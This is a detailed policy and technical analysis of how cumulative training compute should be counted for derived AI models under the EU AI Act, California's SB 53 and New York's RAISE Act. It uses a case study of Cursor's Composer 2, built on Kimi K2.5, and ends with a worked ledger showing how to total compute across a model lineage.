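#### Duties that follow from the one-third rule

The European Commission expects few companies to become providers this way, and describes the rule in its questions and answers as applying only in "exceptional circumstances". Companies that do become providers have limited duties if the original model doesn't have systemic risk. Their technical documentation need only cover the modification, and their copyright policy and training-data summary only the data used for it. If the original model does have systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks.

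A company can modify a model so that its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP without reaching the one-third threshold. Suppose the original model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original. The original provider's model is still below the systemic-risk threshold, and the modifier isn't presumed to be a provider. This gap can arise when the original used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator of a significant change.

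A model's total compute and a company's duties differ especially widely in merging, because the merge itself takes almost no compute. A company that only merges other developers' models will never reach a third of the compute used to train those models, however large the merged model's cumulative total. The rule on merged weights therefore matters mainly for companies that merge their own models or also do substantial training.

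#### Do successive modifications add up?

The guidelines don't explain how to treat a model that is modified several times. Suppose company A trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, company B modifies it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and company C modifies B's version with another 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. B's modification uses 30% of the compute of A's training, so B stays below the one-third threshold. C's modification uses 35% of the compute of A's training, which is above the threshold, but only about 27% of A's and B's combined compute, which is below it.

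| Comparison | Share | Does C become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| C's compute against the version from B | 27% | No |
| C's compute against A's original model | 35% | Yes |
| B's and C's compute together against A's original model | 65% | Yes |

The text gives some support for the comparison with A's original model, because if B's modification was too small to create a new model, the "original model" is arguably still A's. However, C started from B's version and may know nothing about A's training. Adding B's and C's work together would track the total change to the model more closely, but it would also make C responsible for B's decisions.

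The case for adding up modifications is stronger when a single company makes them all. Two modifications of 20% each can change a model as much as one of 40%, and counting them separately would let the company avoid the rule by splitting its training into stages. The Commission already combines all of an original provider's work across the model's lifecycle. Treating each modifier's own work the same way would be consistent and require only records the modifier already has.

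### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, regulates developers of "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, later training such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, and any other significant changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". When a company continues training its own model, the earlier compute clearly counts. The bill doesn't require the same developer to have done the original run, so the total can also include another company's pretraining.

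SB 53's duties, though, fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train it. This most naturally means that the developer must use that much compute itself.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues its training with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model qualifies as a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so on this reading the model has no frontier developer. If one company had carried out both runs, it would have been a frontier developer. The developer definition refers back to the way the model's total is calculated, so one could argue that the second company inherits the earlier compute, but this would make the requirement that the person "has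 used" the compute largely redundant.

The developer test fits one of the aims the Legislature stated in its findings, which was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A company that fine-tunes a very large open model has far fewer resources than the company that trained it. But the Legislature also acknowledged in those findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The current test could miss, for example, a company that makes a large model substantially more dangerous with a modest amount of training.

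New York has adopted almost the same definitions as California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary, the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, counts the original run and later modifications, as California's law does, and also requires the developer to have used the threshold amount of compute.

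The two laws may differ when related companies split the training of a model. New York's definition of "person" includes joint ventures and groups of people acting in concert, so an authority could add together the compute of two subsidiaries working on the same model. California's list of definitions doesn't include "person". The California law combines affiliates' revenues to decide whether a frontier developer is "large", but has no similar provision for their compute. A California authority might still try to combine the training runs, though its statute offers less explicit support than New York's.

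Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under the New York law. The harder case is a company that trains another developer's model further. Whether it counts as a frontier developer depends on the law's developer test.

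Neither state has a specific rule for merged models. Both definitions refer to one original training run and one preceding model, which fits continued pretraining better than a merge of several parents. If the developer trained the branches itself from a common base, their compute plausibly counts as later fine-tuning. Branches that other companies trained are harder to include, because the statutes refer to modifications that "the developer applies".

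Neither law requires a developer to publish its compute figure, even though that figure determines whether the duties apply. The transparency reports cover matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and, for large developers, risk assessments, so outside forecasters cannot rely on them for the figure.

#### Earlier approaches to derived models

New York originally planned to cover some distilled models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill's two kinds of frontier model: those that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, and those produced by distilling a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The bill therefore gave these distilled models the same legal status as the models they were distilled from, without adding the original model's compute to the distilled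 model's total.

Read literally, the definition could pass frontier status down several generations, because a distilled frontier model could become the teacher of another. The cost requirement limited this effect, since students that cost less than $5 million would have fallen outside the definition, even with a powerful teacher. At the price implied by DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million, $5 million would pay for nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, about 3% of the 10^26 threshold.

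Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law has no distillation provision and no dollar threshold. California's SB 53 doesn't mention distillation either. In both states, a distilled model qualifies as a frontier model only if its own training passes the general threshold.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included a separate test for derivatives of the models it covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened an expert group, whose work preceded SB 53. That law instead counts the compute of the original run and later modifications together.

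### Should a teacher's training count?

Casper and colleagues would include a teacher's training compute in the student's total, mainly because developers could otherwise declare less compute while keeping much of the benefit. If a developer trains a private teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a student with 5 × 10^24, counting the teacher brings the student's total to 2.5 × 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total stays below 10^25 unless generating its training data took another 5 × 10^24 or more.

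One objection to counting all of a teacher's compute is that it can greatly overstate the student's abilities, since the student may learn only a small part of what the teacher can do. The Commission already accepts this problem for inherited weights. A developer that prunes a large model to a fraction of its size must count all the compute behind the original, even though the smaller model can't keep all of the original's abilities.

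A more practical objection is that developers often don't know how much compute another company used for its model. They may have bought access to a teacher model's answers without learning its size or training history. Ordinary web data also contains outputs from many models, so a developer may train on them unintentionally. Counting all these teachers would be impossible, and any rule would need a threshold for how much output makes a model a teacher.

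These objections are much weaker when the teacher belongs to the same developer. When DeepSeek used R1 to teach V3, it knew how it had trained R1, so it would need no outside information to count that compute. Because R1 was built on V3's pretraining, a total that counts each run once would add only R1's later training.

The Commission doesn't give a reason for excluding the compute used to train teacher models. It may rely on regulating a powerful teacher directly, since the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has duties once that model is on the EU market. The guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others. A private teacher might meet that test, but the provider's duties for the teacher wouldn't necessarily include evaluating the student. It is reasonable for a legal count to leave out unknown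 teachers from other companies, but the case for leaving out a developer's own private teacher is weak.

### Should open ancestors be exempt?

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out freely available open models when counting compute. On this view, a company that trains an open model a little further adds only a little to what is already available. The exemption would presumably also cover another developer's open model used as a teacher.

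On its own, the exemption would let a developer lower its declared figure by releasing its own base model, continuing to train it, and counting only the second run. In the 100-billion-parameter example, this would reduce the figure from 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the final weights would be the same. Casper and colleagues therefore do not exempt a developer's own recent releases.

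That exception closes the simplest loophole, but a regulator would have to specify how long a release counts as recent and whether a model from a subsidiary or close partner is treated as the developer's own. Otherwise, one company could release a base model and a partner could continue its training, with neither declaring the total compute.

The Commission instead counts an open ancestor's compute in full, then uses the one-third rule to decide whether the company that modified the model has duties. The recorded total can therefore include the compute of all the model's ancestors without imposing duties on every small developer that modifies it. Counting open ancestors also makes the total more useful for predicting the model's abilities, which don't depend on whether its parent was free to download.

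Its weakness is that the modifier has to obtain or estimate the ancestor's compute, and Casper and colleagues point out that records for open models are often incomplete. A modifier without that information can use the fallback thresholds to work out its legal position, but the ancestor's compute remains unknown.

The AI Act exempts providers of open models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Counting inherited compute can therefore remove an exemption that would apply if only the last training run counted.

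The table compares the European guidelines, the two state laws and the proposal by Casper and colleagues.

| Text | Inherited weights | Merged models | Teachers | Open ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Count in full | The training behind all merged weights counts | Training doesn't count, but generating non-public data does | Count like any other ancestor |
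| SB 53 | The original run counts towards the model's total, but the developer must apparently use the threshold amount itself | No specific rule | No provision | No exemption from the model's total, but another company's run probably doesn't count in the developer test |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | No specific rule | No provision, after the removal of the original distillation test | Same as SB 53 |
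| Casper and colleagues | Count unless exempt as open | All branches trained for the project count, including abandoned ones | Count unless exempt as open | Exempt, except for the developer's own recent releases |

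## Which compute figure best predicts a successor's capabilities?

For most successors, cumulative compute is the safest single predictor of capability. Where experiments allow a comparison, cumulative compute has overstated the value of a model's training by a factor of about three, whereas last-run compute can understate it by a factor of more than 100. Neither figure reflects how much a short, well-chosen final training stage can do, so forecasters should revise their predictions once they have test results.

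### The size of the omission

Leaving out a model's ancestors understates its cumulative compute by an omission factor:

omission factor = (ancestors' compute + last-run compute) ÷ last-run compute

If the ancestors supplied a share s of the total compute, the total is 1/(1 − s) times the successor's own compute. This factor is 1.33 for a share of 25%, 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%.

| Model | Ancestors' share | Omission factor | Change in predicted loss | Years of compute growth |
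|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, by its developer's account | 25% | 1.33 | 1.4% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 19 | 14% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B | 99.4% | 166 | 23% | 3.7 |

The fourth column gives the drop in loss that the 2020 scaling law predicts when a forecaster switches from last-run to cumulative compute. The last column uses the growth rate in training compute that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, about fourfold a year. A forecaster who counted only the compute of DeepSeek V3.1's last run would date the model about two years too early.

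Leaving a quarter of the total compute undeclared hardly matters for Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, because the 25% error is smaller than the 30% margin the European Commission accepts in a compute estimate.

The factor also depends on where the last run begins. For Nemotron Ultra, the table includes only the retraining after pruning. Adding the main reinforcement learning run lowers the factor to about 90. For Composer 2, the table lists all of Cursor's own training, which had several stages, as one run. If half of that training was reinforcement learning and a developer declared only that half, the factor would be 2.7.

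### How Composer 2's parent became known

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own model and didn't name the parent, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Sources differ on who discovered that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* credits a developer called Fynn, who posted on X an internal identifier from Cursor's software interface that referred to Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who examined the model.

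Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement on 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss".

Cursor then published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Cursor chose it over GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 partly by testing the models' coding knowledge and how well they kept track of many edits to a file. It then continued K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly of code. Most of the compute for this stage went into sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the context to 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks followed. Finally, Cursor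 used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor.

The report gives the model's size but no token counts or FLOP totals for either stage. The only public indication of scale came from Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, who said that about a quarter of the compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's training.

### What a quarter implies

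We can estimate the base compute from Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). K2.5 descends from Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, which took 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. To make K2.5, Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text, images and video, which took another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

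The two runs add up to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This total leaves out K2.5's training on long documents and videos, which used roughly 0.7 trillion more tokens and would add about 2%. It also leaves out K2.5's post-training, although the checkpoint that Moonshot released had already been post-trained.

Robinson's "base" could mean everything behind K2.5's weights or only the work that turned K2 into K2.5. The two readings give very different totals:

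| What "the base" includes | Base (FLOP) | Cursor's training | Total implied by the quarter | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 and K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| K2.5 only | 2.9 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

On the second reading, the implied total excludes K2's pretraining, so the last column adds it. Both lineage totals exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Cursor's own training exceeds it only on the first reading.

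#### A quarter of what?

Press reports disagree about what Robinson was measuring. eWeek and Particle.news describe it as a quarter of the compute behind the final model, while The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. If The Decoder is right, the compute for reinforcement learning has to be added, and the totals in the table are too low.

The pretraining version is hard to believe. Composer 2 has as many active parameters as its base, so three times the pretraining compute would mean training on about three times as many tokens. That would be 90 trillion tokens, mostly of code, or 45 trillion if "the base" means K2.5 only. Long sequences take more compute per token than the 6ND formula allows for, so the number would be lower, but still very large for a specialist stage.

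Even the version that counts all compute implies a great deal of reinforcement learning. At 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to train on it, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for nearly 70 trillion tokens of coding sessions, or perhaps a few times fewer once attention is included. Cursor could have done this much. But none of the accounts gives a unit, so the quarter may instead have been a share of chip-hours or spending.

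The unit could change the answer considerably. Suppose the quarter is a share of chip-hours, and Cursor's training achieved a third as many operations per hour as Moonshot's because its chips spent much of their time generating text. Cursor's three-quarters of the hours would then contain as many FLOP as the base, and the omission factor would be 2 instead of 1.33. Newer chips, such as the Nvidia B300s Cursor used for continued pretraining, would push the estimate the other way because they perform more operations per hour.

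#### Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, and this time named Kimi K2.5 in the announcement. Cursor claims on the product page that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL" (reinforcement learning). *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), takes this to mean 85% of total compute, but the page doesn't define the total or give a unit.

If the remaining 15% is the base and the unit is FLOP, the omission factor is 1.18. The implied total is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the base includes K2 and 1.9 × 10^25 if it doesn't. In either case, Cursor's training almost doubled relative to the base, from 3 times for Composer 2 to 5.7 times for Composer 2.5, provided that Cursor measured both shares in the same way.

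Composer 2 is probably not an ancestor of Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, both models start from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Composer 2.5's continued pretraining also used a different optimiser from Composer 2's, which suggests that Cursor went back to Kimi K2.5 and ran this stage again. If Cursor had started from Composer 2, the compute used to train Composer 2 would also count towards Composer 2.5's total.

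Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Ten times Composer 2.5's compute could be between 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on what Cursor counted. The new model has no ancestors, but an outsider still needs to know how Cursor counted Composer 2.5's ancestors to estimate the new model's compute from this multiple.

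### Composer 2's scores

If the base model accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's cumulative compute, the fourfold increase over the base would lower loss by about 7% under the 2020 scaling law. Test scores improved very unevenly.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
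| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the daily work of Cursor's own engineers. It gained less than one point, measured against Moonshot's own result, on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in public software projects. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools and in the same kind of sessions that CursorBench uses, so the training suited that test especially well.

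The two scores for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual differ by almost 8 points, though the weights are the same, because the companies ran the test differently, including the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. This gap is about as large as Composer 2's gain over its base in Cursor's own tests. A forecaster who compares scores from different sources could therefore mistake a change of test software for the effect of quadrupling the compute.

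The cumulative figure probably overstates Composer 2's abilities on tasks other than coding. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor trained the model only on code and that it wouldn't be able to write poems or help with taxes. He was probably exaggerating, since K2.5 had already trained on trillions of tokens of general text. But Cursor's additional training is unlikely to have improved the model's general abilities as much as a fourfold increase in compute would suggest.

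Composer 2.5 also codes well in independent tests, not only on Cursor's own benchmark. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 63 on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at their highest settings.

### The case for last-run compute

A developer always knows the compute of its own last run without needing anyone else's records, and the figure describes what that developer added. Some experimental evidence also supports using it to predict capability. After about 500 billion tokens, the model upcycled from OLMo-1B was no more capable than if it had been trained from scratch with the compute of its last run.

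In that example, using cumulative compute instead would have caused an error of about 6% in loss. Using last-run compute for the wrong model causes a much larger error, 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 23% for Nemotron Ultra if their ancestors' training counts in full. The errors differ because a parent's contribution fades only when the last run is long, and a long last run makes up a large share of the total. So in most cases where last-run compute is accurate, cumulative compute can't be very far off. When the last run is short, the parent usually still matters a great deal, and the two figures are far apart.

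A model pruned to a tiny fraction of its parent's size is an exception, which a forecaster can recognise from the final parameter count.

Last-run compute is also easy to manipulate. If a developer divides one long run into ten equal parts and reports only the last, the figure falls by 90% even though the weights are the same. Cumulative compute stays the same however the run is divided.

Forecasters often have reason to treat underestimates and overestimates differently. A government assessing a rival state's models, or a company assessing a competitor's, may be caught unprepared if it underestimates them. Overestimating them wastes effort and perhaps leads to an unnecessary race, but further testing can correct the error. Last-run compute is the worst available figure for anyone who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a rival, because any rival can start from a strong open model and train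 it for a few weeks.

### The case for cumulative compute

Cumulative compute is exact when a second run simply continues the first. It is usually too high when the data or the architecture changes between runs, because part of the earlier training stops being useful.

Cursor tested whether the benefit of one training stage lasts through the next. It applied its continued pretraining to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, using three different amounts of compute. Each version then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after a fixed number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't erase the benefit of the earlier stage, which supports counting that stage's compute. But the experiment covered only three versions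 of one fairly small model, and every stage was about code.

Even when no training is wasted, the order of training can change the result. Moonshot compared three ways of adding images to pretraining while keeping the total numbers of text and image tokens fixed. In one, images made up 10% of the data throughout. In another, the model trained on text alone for the first 80% of the run, and images made up half of the data for the remaining 20%.

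| Test area | Images from the start | Images in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Vision knowledge | 25.8 | 24.2 |
| Vision reasoning | 43.8 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 |

The two versions have the same cumulative compute, but their scores differ by less than 1 point to almost 5. This resembles the difference between a model trained on images from the start and one whose developer added images in a later run. Cumulative compute doesn't capture this difference, though the effect is small compared with that of leaving out the ancestors' compute.

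A successor can be more capable than its cumulative compute would predict, because its developer may use better data than the models on the scaling curve did, or train on the outputs of a strong teacher whose compute isn't in the total. A forecaster who wants to be cautious about a rival should therefore treat the cumulative figure as a starting point and allow for error in either direction.

#### Counting pretraining only

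Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting the compute of the large pretraining run and leaving out everything after it. They saw no empirical basis for a cumulative count, because scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining compute. They also said that fine-tuning used too little compute to make much difference, and that developers, many of them downstream of the original one, fine-tune the same model so often that remeasuring the compute each time would be impractical.

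The first reason still partly holds, because an operation in reinforcement learning may not improve a model as much as one in pretraining. Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. Cursor tested this by giving the model several attempts at each task. Both its average score and its best score rose during training, which suggests that the training also enabled it to solve new problems. This is a reason to count reinforcement learning compute, but it doesn't establish the rate at which to convert it into pretraining compute.

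The second reason no longer holds for models like Composer 2. If K2 and K2.5 provided a quarter of the total compute and most of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, counting only pretraining would leave out most of the lineage's compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a milder example, since its post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining.

Counting only pretraining compute also leaves open whether to include ancestors' compute. Kimi K2.5 has two pretraining runs of about 15 trillion tokens each, so anyone using this rule would have to decide whether to count one or both.

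### The case for the from-scratch equivalent

If a forecaster knew the from-scratch equivalent, it would by definition be the right number to look up on a scaling curve. It can exceed cumulative compute, for example when a developer chooses its data unusually well.

By the time anyone can measure the equivalent, the forecaster already has the successor's test results and no longer needs compute to predict them. The equivalent can still help, for example, to compare the successor with models trained in other ways or to predict its score on a test that nobody has run. A related measure, "effective compute", adjusts for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler similarly consider it a better proxy for risk than raw training compute but much harder to measure.

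The published scaling laws are too imprecise to calculate the equivalent in advance, and the experiments behind them used models much smaller than Composer 2.

The equivalent also depends on the test. For Composer 2, it might be very high on CursorBench, since a fresh model would need the same experience with Cursor's tools. On general knowledge, it could be lower than Kimi K2.5's if Cursor's training made the model forget some of what it knew.

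The equivalent has a further drawback for a forecaster assessing a rival, whose model may not be available to test. It works best as a correction to cumulative compute when experiments justify one, as with a long second stage after upcycling. In that case, a cautious forecaster might publish both the full total and a discounted one, perhaps a third as large.

### The case for a list without a total

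A developer could also list the compute of each training run and let others add it up. This avoids implying that FLOPs of general pretraining, code training and reinforcement learning are interchangeable. Forecasters could then give more weight to the later stages of Composer 2 when predicting coding ability, and to K2 when predicting general knowledge.

A list of each run's compute also contains more information than any total, because anyone who has it can calculate last-run, cumulative or pretraining compute. If Cursor had published a figure for each run, outsiders wouldn't need to guess whether the quarter included K2.

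Leaving out the total has drawbacks, however. Scaling curves and legal thresholds need one number, so readers will add up the list themselves, and some will count shared ancestors twice or add a stage measured in chip-hours to one measured in FLOP. They may also not notice a missing entry. A developer who must declare a total has to state that the list is complete, which makes an omission easier to challenge.

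A declaration is most useful for predicting a successor's capabilities when it gives both the cumulative compute and a list of the figures that make up the total. The total helps prevent large underestimates, and the list lets a forecaster discount individual figures where the evidence supports it.

### When a small final stage changes a lot

Capability doesn't always depend on the amount of compute, which is a problem for all of these figures. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a final stage adds 1% to a model's compute but has the effect of a fivefold increase, cumulative compute rises by 1% while the from-scratch equivalent rises by 400%. With a 20-fold effect, the error is as large as the one from leaving out the ancestors of DeepSeek V3.1.

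Kimi K2.5 illustrates how a final stage can achieve so much. After pretraining, models of this kind can't automatically use tools on images, for example to crop a picture or count the objects in it. Moonshot taught K2.5 to do this by fine-tuning it on text alone, with the image operations written as short programs. Adding image examples to the fine-tuning gave much worse results in preliminary experiments. *Kimi K2.5* attributes the text-only version's success to the joint pretraining, which had already linked the model's handling of text and images.

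The next stage, reinforcement learning on visual tasks, also improved K2.5's scores on text benchmarks. Its score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

This objection is a reason to test models after each important change, regardless of how much their compute changed. It is sometimes taken as a reason to concentrate on the last run, but when a small stage has a large effect, last-run compute understates the result more than any other figure, because it counts only that stage. K2.5's text-only fine-tuning also seems to have worked by drawing on abilities from a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. The same stage would probably have achieved little on a weak parent.

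Improvements can also come from the design of the training. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench, up from 52.2 for Composer 2. Cursor's own training compute had nearly doubled, if its two shares are comparable. But Cursor had also made 25 times as many synthetic tasks and begun using written hints to correct specific mistakes at the point where they occurred. The published results don't separate the effects of these changes.

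### Measuring the change in behaviour

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) ask when a modified model has changed enough that it should count as a new one. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The Commission's guidelines rely mainly on compute, through the one-third rule. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models directly, with measures such as compute or the amount of data as substitutes that are easier to obtain.

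Their preferred method gives each model a level in four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult a question it can answer. The distance between the original model (o) and the altered one (a) is the sum of the differences:

d = Σ |C_o,i − C_a,i|

C_o,i is the original model's level in domain i, and C_a,i is the altered model's. If one modification raises a model's level in the first domain by 1 and a later one raises its level in the second domain by 1, the total distance is 2. Successive changes add up as long as they don't reverse each other. The measure could therefore handle a model that several companies modify in turn, a case that the one-third rule leaves unclear.

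The other method compares the models' answers question by question. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so the score corrects for that:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 1 means the models always agree with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. This method is better at detecting narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

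The methods can give different answers from each other and from compute. Cursor claims to have used three times as much compute as the base, which would put Composer 2 far above the one-third threshold. But if most of the change was in coding, its levels in four broad domains might not move much. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this because they think a general-purpose model should count as new only when its behaviour changes broadly. A forecaster worried about one dangerous skill may care more about a narrow change, and would learn more from a test of that skill than from the broad profile or the compute figure.

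They set no threshold for any of these measures, since they regard choosing one as a policy decision. They recommend experiments to test how well compute and other proxies predict changes in behaviour. They know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon.

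## What must a lineage record contain?

A lineage record needs an entry for each checkpoint and for each step that produced one checkpoint from others. If the entries use fixed fields instead of free text, a program can add up a model's compute without anyone having to interpret the developer's description.

| Entry | Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights | Recognising the same checkpoint under any name |
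| Checkpoint | Total and active parameters | Applying 6ND correctly and noticing a change of size |
| Checkpoint | Owner | Working out which company has legal duties, and whom to ask for missing figures |
| Step | Operation, such as pretraining, merging or pruning | Choosing a discount for the parent's compute |
| Step | Hashes of the parents | Drawing the graph and finding shared ancestors |
| Step | Tokens processed | Checking the FLOP figure |
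| Step | FLOP, with an error margin | Calculating a total and its range |
| Step | Change of data | Judging how much earlier training still helps on a given task |
| Step | Mixing weights, for merges | Discounting a parent that contributed little |

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and the same file always gives the same hash. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) uses a common type, SHA-256, to identify a model. The hash changes if a single weight changes, but also if identical weights are saved in another format. The record therefore needs an entry for each conversion that links the two files and lists zero training compute.

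The token field has to give the number of tokens processed, including repeats, because using only the dataset's size can understate the compute. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens. It estimates the compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Applying 6ND to the dataset's size would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

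The FLOP field needs a note on how the figure was calculated. For another model, the Commission multiplies 370,000 chip-hours by the chip's rated speed and assumes that training achieved half of that speed, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If training actually achieved 40% of the rated speed, the figure falls to 5.3 × 10^23. A reader can make that correction only if the developer recorded the chip-hours and the assumed percentage separately.

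### A worked ledger

Suppose a developer pretrains A, a model with 50 billion parameters. It trains one copy of A on code to make B and another on mathematics to make C, then merges B and C to make M. Finally, it upcycles M and trains the result further to make U. U has eight experts in two-thirds of its layers, with two active for each token. If feed-forward weights make up three-quarters of M, U has 225 billion parameters, 75 billion of them active.

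| Checkpoint | Operation | Parents | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining on general text | None | 50 billion | 10 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| B | Continued pretraining on code | A | 50 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |
| C | Continued pretraining on mathematics | A | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| M | Merge, 60% B and 40% C | B, C | 50 billion | None | Negligible |
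| U | Upcycling and further training | M | 75 billion | 2 trillion | 9 × 10^23 |

To find U's cumulative compute, a program starts at U and works backwards, keeping a list of checkpoints to visit. At each checkpoint, it adds the FLOP for the step that produced it to the total, then puts its parents on the list unless they are already listed or visited. It stops when the list is empty.

| Checkpoint visited | FLOP added | Running total |
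|---|---|---|
| U | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| M | Negligible | 9 × 10^23 |
| B | 6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| C | 3 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| A | 3.0 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 |

The program reaches A through B and again through C, but it adds A's compute only once. The total is 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The last-run compute is the figure in U's own entry, 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the total.

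A simpler program might calculate each model's total as its own step plus the totals of its parents. That gives 3.6 × 10^24 for B and 3.3 × 10^24 for C, so 6.9 × 10^24 for M and 7.8 × 10^24 for U. The total for U is 63% too high because it counts A's pretraining twice.

Even the correct program can count A twice if the record identifies models by name. B's entry might name the original copy of A while C's names a copy that someone uploaded elsewhere. The program would treat them as different models and again return 7.8 × 10^24. Such copies are common on Hugging Face, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025). If the record identifies models by a hash of their files instead, identical copies have the same hash and the program counts A once.

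If C had started from a checkpoint of A saved at 8 trillion tokens, A would need two entries, one of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and one of 6 × 10^23. C's cumulative compute would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^24, but U's would stay the same because B inherits the whole run.

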